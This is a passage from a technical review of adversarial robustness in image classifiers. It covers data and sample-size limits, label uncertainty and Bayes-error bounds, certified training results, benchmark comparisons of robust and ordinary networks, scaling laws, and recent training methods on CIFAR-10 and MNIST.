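An ordinary network that also memorises the neighbourhood of each training image has perfect robust accuracy on the training set, but on new inputs its clean accuracy is high and its robust accuracy is poor. The memorisation takes only about N × d extra weights, where N is the number of training images and d is the input dimension. Adversarial training might therefore produce such a network, and Li and Li prove that it does for a two-layer convolutional network on simplified image data.

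The exponential sizes are worst cases, and real images may be easier. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) obtains a milder requirement by assuming that the function to be learned is smooth and that the correct label is fairly certain for every input.

### How much data robustness needs

Even a network of unlimited size can lack the examples it needs. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that for any number n of training examples there are classification problems with all of these properties:

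- Some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning method always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51%, barely better than guessing.

For n = 50,000, the construction has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed but arbitrary rule φ assigns a label of +1 or −1 to each of their 4,194,304 combinations. The last feature equals the label times a tiny number δ.

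An ordinary classifier uses the sign of the last feature and is always right. An attacker can set that feature to zero with a change of size δ, so a robust classifier has to compute φ. The training set covers at most 1.2% of the combinations. Because φ is arbitrary, the labels of those combinations can't be used to predict the rest, where the classifier does no better than chance on average. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 1.2% + 98.8%/2, or 50.6%.

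The theorem of Yang and colleagues applies to this problem. Two examples with different labels must differ in at least one of the first 22 features, so the classes are at least 2 apart in l∞ and a perfectly robust classifier exists. However, 50,000 examples are too few to identify it. Nakkiran's second construction is similar, except that the obstacle is the difficulty of computing the robust rule.

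Prach and Lampert also give an upper limit on the data required. If some classifier is correct throughout an l∞ radius of δ and all d features lie between 0 and 1, then 37 × ⌈1/δ⌉ᵈ examples are enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier to reach 99% average robust accuracy at half that radius, where ⌈1/δ⌉ is 1/δ rounded up. With δ = 0.106, half the minimum distance on CIFAR-10, the limit is 37 × 10³⁰⁷² images. Real images vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways. Prach and Lampert estimate about 28, based on the distances between images. Even with this lower figure, typical test images would have close neighbours only if there were around 10³¹ training images.

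### Measurements on subsets of CIFAR-10

Neural networks need much less data than the nearest-neighbour classifier, but they still need a lot. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose layers never enlarge the distance between two inputs, so the margin directly gives a certificate. They used CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes, with more passes through the smaller ones to keep the computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 36/255 by about five points. More computation on the same data helped much less.

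Neither capacity nor architecture limited the results. The networks could fit the training set almost perfectly even at a radius of 1, and changing only the loss function took one architecture from 93.2% clean accuracy with no certified accuracy to 76.8% clean and 61.7% certified accuracy.

To see which information robust networks can use, Prach and Lampert split the images into principal components. These are directions in the space of images, ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on some of the components:

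| Components kept | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean test accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy on training images | Certified accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 89% | 61% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

The last 2,560 components account for only 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network classifies 85% of new images correctly from them. A robust network cannot use them, because a small change to the image can overwrite them. These components resemble the tiny last feature in the theorem and the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues.

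They explain only part of the difficulty. Without them, an ordinary network still reaches 91% accuracy, while certified accuracy stays at 61%. So the first 512 components contain enough information to classify most images. The robust network fits 89% of its training images with these components, but it generalizes poorly to new images.

### Generated images

Researchers have since enlarged the training set with images from diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic pictures. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that, without such images, the robust generalization gap on CIFAR-10 reached nearly 60 points by the end of training. The gap shrank with more generated images.

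Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, list results for networks trained with the TRADES loss at an l∞ radius of 8/255:

| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| 1 million | 91.12% | 63.35% |
| 20 million | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The networks also differ in size and training time, so the extra images do not account for the whole improvement. Still, clean and robust accuracy rise together, as expected if much of the earlier conflict between them came from poor generalization. The clean accuracy in the last row is close to the 2020 ordinary network's 93.81%, although ordinary training would also benefit from extra images.

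A shortage of real photographs cannot be the only obstacle, because the diffusion model learned from the same CIFAR-10 training images and only makes better use of them. Huang and colleagues trained the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. Without any generated images, this raised clean accuracy from 84.62% to 89.18% and robust accuracy from 55.27% to 57.71%. Combined with 50 million generated images and a different architecture, it reached 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy.

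*Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) found that generated images also help networks with certificates, removing most of the generalization gap and adding up to 5.28 points of certified accuracy. But the best certified accuracy at an l∞ radius of 8/255 was only 41.78%. As with dropout on SVHN, accuracy stayed low despite the small gap because these networks could not fit their training data robustly either.

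Larger networks can fit more, but they need more data. *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that enlarging its certified networks without adding images kept raising clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, and attributes this to the small data sets.

Improving robustness and accuracy together by scaling up training takes a lot of computation. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) cites a CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% accuracy under attack after training on 300 million generated images, with more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to the scaling law fitted in that work, accuracy under attack levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take around 10³⁰ operations, up to a billion times as many.

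## Inputs whose correct label changes or is uncertain within the perturbation radius

If the correct label changes within the perturbation radius, a locally robust network must mislabel some input within that radius, however much data and computation go into training. A similar problem arises when the correct label is uncertain, for instance because a small photograph could show either a cat or a dog.

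### Changes that alter the correct label

An invariance-based adversarial example is an altered input whose correct label has changed but whose predicted label has not. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) introduced the term in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, without limiting the size of the change. They built a network that loses no information before its final step, so they could run it backwards. For each photograph, the network computes class scores and many other numbers that are not used for classification. They combined the class scores of one photograph, A, with the other numbers from another, B, and computed the image that produces this combination. It looked like B, but the network gave it exactly A's probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes.

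If changes can be any size, every misclassified image is an invariance-based example, because one can treat it as an altered version of some image that correctly has the predicted label. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) therefore limits the size of the change. One of its examples has two classes of points in 500 dimensions, at distances of 1 and 1.3 from the origin. The classifier ignores ten of the coordinates and measures the length of the rest, which gives the right answer for nearly every test point. But an attacker can move a point from distance 1 to distance 1.3 by changing only the ignored coordinates. This takes a change of about 0.7 in the l2 norm for a typical point. The classifier's label stays the same even though the correct label has changed, so a test of local robustness would not detect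 the error.

### Altered digits with new labels

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such errors on MNIST at l∞ radii of 0.3 and 0.4. At a radius of 0.4, a black pixel can rise to a brightness of 0.4 and a white one can fall to 0.6. They altered each test image as follows:

1. Choose a different digit as the target, such as a 7 or a 4 for an image of a 1.
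2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize the training images of the target digit within set limits, and find the version closest to the test image.
3. Move every pixel of the test image towards that version by at most the radius.

They made 100 such images for each radius, and one of them also altered 50 test images by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on the same new label:

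| Images | Radius | Successful alterations |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | – | 0% |
| Altered automatically | 0.3 | 21% |
| Altered by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Altered automatically | 0.4 | 37% |
| Altered by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

Another automatic method was designed to change as few pixels as possible, with no limit on how much each one could change. It succeeded on 55% of images, and its successful alterations changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average.

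Tramèr and colleagues then checked how often several classifiers gave the successfully altered images the label that people now chose:

| Classifier | Unaltered images | Radius 0.3 | Radius 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained at radius 0.3 | 99% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 99% | 0% | 8% |

Binary-ABS is robust largely because it rounds every pixel to black or white. If an attacker raises a black pixel to 0.4, rounding makes it black again, which removes noise but also removes a new stroke that people can see. The ordinary network predicted more of the new labels correctly, but it also missed most of them at a radius of 0.3. The column for that radius uses only about 20 images, so 33% is about seven images.

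Certification did not prevent these errors. For 87% of the MNIST test images, one network provably keeps the original label everywhere within a radius of 0.4, even where that label has become wrong. On the 100 automatically altered images, its label matched the original label 96% of the time and the label people chose 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched the label people chose only 12% of the time. People chose a new label for 37% of the automatically altered images and 88% of the hand-altered ones, so these rates of agreement with people are what one would expect if the network never changed its label when the digit changed.

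### A single radius and two kinds of error

Tramèr and colleagues argue that no single radius can rule out both excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance. Suppose the nearest image with a different correct label is 0.3 away from a given digit, and harmlessly brightening the whole image changes it by 0.4. A model that classifies the digit correctly and keeps its prediction constant within a radius of 0.4 will mislabel the nearer image, but if the radius is below 0.3, the model may still misclassify the brightened digit.

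- With a radius of 0.25, local robustness does not cover the brightened image, so the network may misclassify it.
- With a radius of 0.4, it covers the brightened image but also the one that now shows a different digit, so the network must misclassify the latter.
- With a radius of 0.35, the network must misclassify the new digit and may still misclassify the brightened one.

A smaller radius for images that are easy to turn into another digit would avoid the forced errors, but it would not cover larger changes that leave the digit the same.

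A better measure of distance could solve the problem if it placed every image of a digit closer to all other images of that digit than to any image of a different digit. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a measure is as hard as the classification task, because anyone who had it could label any image correctly by finding the nearest match among one example of each digit.

The choice of radius does not explain all of their results. Networks they trained at larger radii matched people's labels less often, but even training at radii below 0.1 made the match worse than an ordinary network's. A network adversarially trained at a radius of 0.2 had almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, where its robust accuracy was 6%. Yet it missed more of the new digits at that distance than an ordinary network did, so its unwanted invariance extended further than its robustness.

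The usual radii for photographs are much smaller than those for MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that l∞ changes of 25/255 can reliably mislead people about CIFAR-10 images, and that changes of 32/255 can turn one class into another. Most CIFAR-10 experiments use 8/255 or 2/255, so the MNIST results at 0.3 and 0.4 do not directly apply to them.

### Why test accuracy does not reveal these errors

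Robust accuracy uses the original image's label, so it counts a network as correct for calling an image a 1 even after the image has been altered into a 4. The test set also contains no such altered digits. Yang and colleagues found that MNIST training images of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, but people saw a different digit in images only 0.3 from a test image. Distances between images in the dataset therefore do not show how much an image can be altered before its correct label changes. MNIST consists of centred, straightened digits, and even an unlimited supply of them might not include the altered images.

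A network can also learn a feature that predicts the label only in the recorded data. In a simplified version of a dataset that Tramèr and colleagues construct, the first feature is +0.5 or −0.5, and its sign is the correct label. The second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 99% of the recorded data, but in barely more than half of all possible inputs. A classifier that uses only the second feature is 99% accurate on the recorded data and locally robust up to a radius of 0.99. An attacker can change the correct label by shifting the first feature by slightly more than 0.5, but the classifier's answer stays the same. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is such a feature. It helps to identify 8s, but a thickly drawn 1 could have just as many.

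Rotating and shifting the digits during adversarial training made the networks' labels match people's more often, but at large radii these networks still did worse than an ordinary network.

### Blurring the classes

Zhang and Sun extend the problem to uncertain labels. They start from the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach on a data distribution. It is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. If an image shows a cat 90% of the time and a dog 10% of the time, even the best classifier is wrong about it 10% of the time.

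Zhang and Sun describe the conflict between overlapping neighbourhoods of different classes as blurring, which replaces each class's density at a point with its average over the surrounding neighbourhood. Adding random noise from within the radius to every input and keeping its label produces the same distribution. Zhang and Sun prove that blurring never lowers the Bayes error.

A prediction that stays correct under every change within the radius also stays correct under random changes within it, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 1 minus the Bayes error of the data distribution blurred by those random changes.

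If two equally common classes lie on a line, with class A spread evenly from 0 to 1 and class B from 1 to 2, a classifier that switches from A to B at 1 makes no errors, so the Bayes error is zero. Blurring with a radius of 0.1 makes the density of A fall steadily from 1 to 0 between 0.9 and 1.1, while the density of B rises from 0 to 1. The classes then overlap, and the Bayes error is 2.5%.

The best robust accuracy is 90%, lower than the resulting limit of 97.5%. An attacker can push every input between 0.9 and 1.1 across the switching point, and these make up 10% of all inputs. Moving the switching point to 1.05 protects some inputs of class A but exposes equally many of class B, so this doesn't raise the maximum. Random noise moves only some of these inputs across, so the blurred Bayes error underestimates the lowest possible robust error.

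Zhang and Sun therefore use a stricter formula. It counts as error all the blurred probability within one radius of the blurred distribution's decision boundary, plus the label uncertainty elsewhere. In the example, this gives an error of exactly 10%.

The formula can also overstate the error. If class B instead covers the range from 1.2 to 2.2, there is a gap of 0.2 between the classes, and a classifier that switches at 1.1 is right for every input and every change smaller than 0.1. The formula still gives a maximum accuracy of 97.5%, because blurring spreads 2.5% of the probability into the gap and the formula counts all of it as error, even though no real inputs fall there. Its result is therefore an estimate and not always a true upper limit.

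On Moons, an artificial dataset with two features and a known distribution, the estimate was close to the certified accuracy that training achieved. At a radius of 0.15, blurring raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. The formula allowed a certified accuracy of at most 85.72%, and a trained network reached 84.24%.

Accuracy can be higher under the weaker requirement in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), that a prediction hold for most changes within the radius. The Bayes error still limits accuracy, but the limit corresponds to the one for strict robustness over a much smaller neighbourhood.

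### The CIFAR-10 bound and certified results

For CIFAR-10 at an l∞ radius of 2/255, Zhang and Sun calculate a maximum certified accuracy of 67.49%. They compare this with actual results of 53.89% in 2017 and 62.84% in 2023, and suggest that label uncertainty helps explain the slow progress.

The 2023 result comes from certified training, which minimizes an upper bound on the network's worst loss within the radius, or an approximation of that bound. The leading methods use interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a range for every number in the network. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) gives a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1. Their sum lies between −2 and 2, a ReLU unit turns this into a range from 0 to 2, and subtracting the result from 2 again gives a range from 0 to 2. These ranges take little computation but are often too wide, and forcing them to be narrow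 lowers accuracy. SABR therefore computes them only for a small box around an adversarial example, while MTL-IBP combines the IBP loss with the loss under a PGD attack.

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with carefully tuned settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy:

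| Result at 2/255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SABR, as published in 2023 | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | 78.82% | 64.41% |
| SABR, Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96% | 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% |

Certified accuracy has risen by 1.7 points since 2023 and is still about 3 points below the bound. The real improvement may be smaller, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the test images, as is common. When they chose the settings on held-out training images, every method did worse at this radius. More verification time would probably add little, since cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best combinations unchanged.

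At a radius of 8/255, certified accuracy rose only from 34.97% for IBP in 2021 to about 35.4% in both comparisons. This plateau comes from the training methods rather than the data, because a different kind of certified network, trained with generated images, had already reached 41.78% in 2023. Both comparisons also leave out randomized smoothing, which certifies a network's most common answer under random noise, so they do not show whether any certified result exceeds 67.49% at 2/255.

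Accuracy under attack has exceeded that figure. In Mao and colleagues' comparison, an adversarially trained network classified 88.67% of unaltered images correctly and 72.41% under AutoAttack at radius 2/255. The attack result does not prove robustness, and their verifier could not certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. But if the bound held, AutoAttack would have missed adversarial examples for about 5% of all test images. For the certified networks in the same comparison, accuracy under attack exceeds certified accuracy by at most 3.3 percentage points at this radius, though those networks are easier to verify.

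The bound is probably too low, and results at larger radii make it even less plausible. If it held, the network trained on 300 million generated images, which has 74% accuracy under attack at 8/255, would have to be vulnerable even at 2/255 on at least 6.5% of test images where the attack found no adversarial example.

### Estimated overlap and measured distances

The bound depends on how much the classes overlap, which nobody can observe directly for photographs. Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump of probability around every training image and adds up the bumps within each class. The width of the bumps strongly affects the result. Suppose one class has a single recorded input at 0, the other has one at 1, and each bump is a normal distribution. The estimated Bayes error is below one in a million with a standard deviation of 0.1, but 16% with a standard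 deviation of 0.5.

CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class in 3,072 dimensions, so almost all of the estimated density lies where there are no images. Yang and colleagues found that neighbourhoods of radius 2/255 around the images would have to be more than 13 times as large before any two from different classes touched. If the images were the whole distribution, blurring would create no overlap and the accuracy limit would be 100%. The 32.5% error that Zhang and Sun calculate therefore comes from the probability their estimate places between the images.

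Some researchers argue that classes can overlap even if the recorded images are well separated. Taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and when people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, more than a third of the images received more than one label. The distances between images cannot reveal this uncertainty, because each photograph appears in the dataset once, with a single label. An image that could show a cat or a dog may be far from every other image and still have no certain label.

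The effect of this uncertainty depends on how robustness is measured. Under Zhang and Sun's strictest definition, the network's prediction for every possible example in the neighbourhood must match that example's own label, so even slight uncertainty is enough to cause failure. If each of 1,000 neighbours independently has a 99% chance of matching, the chance that all of them match is 0.004%. As the number of sampled neighbours grew, scores under this definition fell from 84.24% to almost zero on Moons and from 60.12% to 54.26% on CIFAR-10.

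Standard certified accuracy uses one recorded label per test image, so slight uncertainty lowers it much less. If a third of the images had a 5% chance of carrying a different label, the best possible accuracy would fall by only 1.7 points. Zhang and Sun estimate that the Bayes error before blurring is between 3.1% and 5.2% for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, so at least 27 of the 32.5 points must come from the blurring and from the estimated boundary between the classes. For a loss that large to be real, more than a quarter of the photographs would have to lie within two brightness steps per pixel of a point where a different label becomes more likely. Changes that small are barely visible, so probably few photographs are that close.

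## Measured accuracy of robust image classifiers

Zhang and Sun's accuracy limit depends on how they estimate the overlap between classes, whereas benchmarks measure the accuracy that robust classifiers achieve. On CIFAR-10, the best ordinary classifier labels 99.5% of unaltered test images correctly, while the ten most robust classifiers average 93.65%. Robust training does not account for the whole difference, because these classifiers also differ in architecture and training data.

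### Choosing an ordinary classifier for comparison

Papers on robust training usually give a model's clean and robust accuracy, but not the accuracy that ordinary training would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this figure for 186 robust models. The models come from *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), which lists each model's clean accuracy and its accuracy under AutoAttack.

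Bunzel compares each robust model with several ordinary ones. One is the best model on Papers with Code, a website that collects published results. Another has the same architecture, or arrangement of layers, as the robust model.

The gap in clean accuracy between a robust network and an ordinary one depends on whether the ordinary network has the same architecture or is the best available. WideResNet-28-10 is a residual network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. Trained robustly with 20 million generated images, it has a clean accuracy of 92.44% on CIFAR-10. The same architecture reaches 96.0% with ordinary training, and the best ordinary model of any kind reaches 99.5%. The robust network is therefore 3.6 points below an ordinary network of the same design and 7.1 points below the best ordinary model. The 3.5-point difference between the two ordinary models comes from better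 architectures and training on much larger image collections.

Robust training may still reduce accuracy by more than 3.6 points, since the ordinary network was trained without the 20 million extra images. Bunzel also compares each robust model with the best ordinary model of its own year. This hardly changes the results, because the best CIFAR-10 result dates from 2020 and the best ImageNet result from 2022.

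### The cost on four benchmarks

CIFAR-100 contains the same kind of small photographs as CIFAR-10, but in 100 classes. The gaps below are the average number of percentage points by which the robust models' clean accuracy falls short:

| Data set and radius | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to best model | Gap to same or similar architecture | Gap to exactly the same architecture |
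|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, l2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, l∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, l∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

For 94 models, Bunzel found no published result for the exact architecture and used the result for a related one. This seems to have led to an error on CIFAR-100. The most robust CIFAR-100 model, a WideResNet-70-16, has a clean accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel reports a gap of 20.21 points. This implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%, which is the figure VanillaBench uses for this architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 reaches only 80.75% on CIFAR-100, which would make the gap 5.6 points. The last column avoids this problem but covers only ten CIFAR-100 models.

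In two cases a robust model is more accurate than its reference network, by 0.40 points on the l2 benchmark and by 0.39 on ImageNet. Neither case is good evidence that a network can be made robust without losing accuracy. The l2 case uses a reference with a related architecture, and the ordinary network is more accurate in every comparison on that benchmark where the architectures match exactly. On ImageNet, Bunzel used reference networks trained with an older recipe, although better-trained versions exist.

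The loss of accuracy is smallest on the l2 benchmark, where the attacks are weaker. If an l∞ attack changes all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255, the change has an l2 norm of 1.74, about three and a half times the l2 benchmark's radius of 0.5. The WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* appears on both the l∞ and l2 lists for CIFAR-10 in RobustBench. The version trained for l∞ attacks has 93.25% clean accuracy and 70.69% robust accuracy, and the version trained for l2 attacks has 95.54% and 84.97%.

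The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. On ImageNet, robust models from 2019 were on average 25.0 percentage points less accurate than that year's best ordinary model. For robust models from 2024, the average gap was 13.7 points. On CIFAR-10, the average gap fell from 12.4 to 8.1 points over the same period.

### Checking the range against RobustBench

The choice of models affects these averages. As of May 2026, RobustBench's table of downloadable models contains 75 robust CIFAR-10 models for the l∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 98 in VanillaBench. RobustBench's full leaderboard is longer than this table because some models are not yet available for download and some researchers do not want theirs in the table.

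The 75 downloadable models have a mean clean accuracy of 88.20%, which is 11.3 points below the best ordinary model, compared with 12.0 points for the models in VanillaBench. The smallest gap is 4.27 points in both lists. The largest is 19.7 points among the downloadable models and 54.8 in VanillaBench, which includes a model with a clean accuracy of 44.73%. The average gap is therefore fairly reliable, but the largest gap depends on which weak models a list includes.

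The sources also disagree about which model is the most robust. Bunzel names MeanSparse, with 75.28% under AutoAttack. The RobustBench table lists it at 73.10%, second to a network with 73.71%. Croce and colleagues rank models by the lowest robust accuracy found by any attack, so a stronger attack than AutoAttack probably explains the lower figure. The two networks have almost the same clean accuracy, 93.60% and 93.68%, so the choice between them hardly affects the estimate of how much clean accuracy is lost for robustness.

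Croce and colleagues generally exclude from both lists any models that use randomness or run an optimization for each prediction, because such steps often make attacks harder to carry out without making the model more robust. The newest models in the table date from 2024.

### A scaling law for robust accuracy

Poor generalization explains much of the conflict between clean and robust accuracy, so larger networks and more data should help. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the size of this effect in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated CIFAR-10 images, using the TRADES loss and an l∞ radius of 8/255.

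The images came from seven generators with FID scores ranging from 35.54 to 1.65. FID, the usual measure of generator quality, compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is 0 for a perfect match.

For a network with N parameters trained on D images, the fitted law is

loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + B/D^0.23 + E,

where B = 9.89 × (1 + FID)^(−0.28) and E = 0.48 × (1 + FID)^0.16.

The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the number of images grows. E remains however large both become, and only better images can lower it. The loss is the TRADES loss on attacked test images. Bartoldson and colleagues convert it into accuracy with a second fitted formula, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. Together the two formulas predict:

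| Parameters | Images | FID | Loss | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 500 million | 1.65 | 0.697 | 73.5% |
| 3.16 billion | 5 billion | 1.65 | 0.640 | 77.7% |
| 316 million | 500 million | 0 | 0.640 | 77.8% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1.65 | 0.561 | 83.7% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 0.480 | 89.8% |

The attack here is PGD with 40 steps, which typically gives accuracies about one point higher than AutoAttack.

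Computation is proportional to N × D, so the second row takes 100 times as much as the first and gains about four points of accuracy. Perfect images would bring the same gain without a larger network or more images. With the best generator in the study, accuracy would stay below 84% even with unlimited computation. The predicted plateau near 90% assumes images that no generator can yet make.

The law also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between network size and data. When the images are good, the network and the data set should grow at about the same rate. Earlier researchers had made their networks too large. The previous record holder had 267 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 70.69%. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% with the same amount of computation.

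A WideResNet-94-16 trained with more computation reached 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its training data mixed real CIFAR-10 images with 500 million generated samples, some of them repeats. It ranks first in the RobustBench table. Its robust accuracy is 3.0 points higher than the previous record holder's, and its clean accuracy is 0.4 points higher.

The plateau is an extrapolation far beyond the data. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a more complex formula, in which the loss that remains with perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48. The same conversion then gives a plateau of about 87%. Both fits describe WideResNets trained with one method, so a better architecture or training method could have a higher limit. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend looking for such improvements, because approaching the plateau by scale alone would take about 3,000 years on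 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of 2024.

### Attacked images that no longer match their labels

A plateau below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the original object. To check this, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the altered images, and the team members then labelled the unaltered versions.

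On average, the people gave about 64% of the altered images their original label. Assuming they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers chose the original class, or if one chose it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3% of the test set) were invalid. In 39% of these, most labellers chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

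Tramèr and colleagues had found that people read some altered digits as a new digit while robust networks kept the old label. Here the network's label changed, and people often agreed with the change. The benchmark still counts the new label as an error even when people agree with it.

Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. This is still well below the 96.46% that Bartoldson and colleagues estimate for people on the same images, so invalid images explain only part of the network's errors. The corrected figure is also somewhat inflated, because nobody examined the images the network classified correctly, and any invalid ones among them still count as correct.

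The human estimate is close to the predicted plateau of 89.8%, and Bartoldson and colleagues take this as support for both figures. The match is limited evidence, however. All three people belonged to the research team. They also mislabelled some of the unaltered images, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. Finally, the set of invalid images depends on the network, because AutoAttack computes each change to fool that particular network.

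In May 2026, the network's 73.71% was still the highest robust accuracy in the RobustBench table. Huang and colleagues' 2026 network has a robust accuracy of 72.03% and a clean accuracy of 95.13%, only 4.4 points below that of the best ordinary model.

### Different treatment for difficult training images

Some recent methods try to reduce the loss of clean accuracy that comes with robustness, without using more data, by changing how a network learns from difficult images. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the network classifies correctly but misclassifies after an attack with a tenth of the usual radius. Weakening the attacks on these images during training hardly affected robust accuracy, and it improved clean accuracy when the attack strength was suitable. Weakening the attacks on all the other images made the network much less robust.

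Their method, RAAT, therefore uses a small, fixed perturbation for images near the decision boundary. It also adds a penalty, which works as follows:

1. Make two randomly modified copies of an image, for example by cropping it differently.
2. Attack each copy, and blend the two attacked copies into one image.
3. Penalise the network if its output for the blend differs from the same blend of its outputs for the two unattacked copies.

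The aim is for the network's internal features to change in proportion to the input, as long as the label stays the same. Krishnanunni and Bui-Thanh's stability penalty instead pulls the features of similar inputs together.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, study hard examples, the images that a network misclassifies most often during training. After ordinary training on only the 10,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images, a network classified 77.60% of clean test images correctly, almost as many as one trained on the 10,000 easiest. After adversarial training on the hardest images, clean accuracy was 19.92% and robust accuracy was 8.68%, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

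Adversarial training memorises hard images when they are in the training set. Leaving out the 10,000 hardest raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered clean accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%.

Lee and colleagues therefore keep the hard images but soften their labels. If the target for the correct class is 0.7 instead of 1 for the hardest image, it is 0.85 for an image half as difficult, and the other nine classes share the remaining 0.15. Training then pushes the network less strongly to memorise images whose labels are uncertain.

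Both methods improve on the training they start from. These are their results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, with clean accuracy before the slash and robust accuracy after it:

| Change to training | Network | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAAT, added to adversarial training | ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| RAAT, added to adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
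| Softer labels, added to adversarial training | WideResNet-28-10 | 87.19% / 51.80% | 87.13% / 54.03% |
| Softer labels, added to TRADES | WideResNet-28-10 | 85.66% / 54.08% | 85.36% / 55.19% |

The RAAT figures come from AutoAttack and the others from a similar attack called A³, so the two methods' results are not directly comparable. Softer labels improve robust accuracy and leave clean accuracy almost unchanged. RAAT slightly improves both. According to Bunzel, an ordinary ResNet-18 reaches 93.02% on clean images, so even with RAAT the robust version is 9.3 points less accurate on them.

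On SVHN, softer labels raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but under the stronger A³ attack they raised it only from 35.20% to 42.01%.

### What an average of the two accuracies hides

Researchers often rank such methods by the average of clean and robust accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Wang and colleagues, two earlier methods, MAIL and ADR, have almost the same average:

| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average |
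|---|---|---|---|
| MAIL | 60.74% | 22.44% | 41.59% |
| ADR | 56.54% | 26.42% | 41.48% |

MAIL has a slightly higher average than ADR. Its clean accuracy is 4.2 points higher, but its robust accuracy is 4.0 points lower. RAAT has the highest average in the same comparison, 42.09%, although it is less robust than ADR and less accurate on clean images than MAIL.

The simple average of a classifier's accuracy on unaltered and altered inputs equals its expected accuracy only if attackers alter half of all inputs. If they alter 1%, MAIL's expected accuracy is 60.4% and ADR's is 56.2%. ADR is more accurate than MAIL only if attackers alter more than about 51% of inputs.

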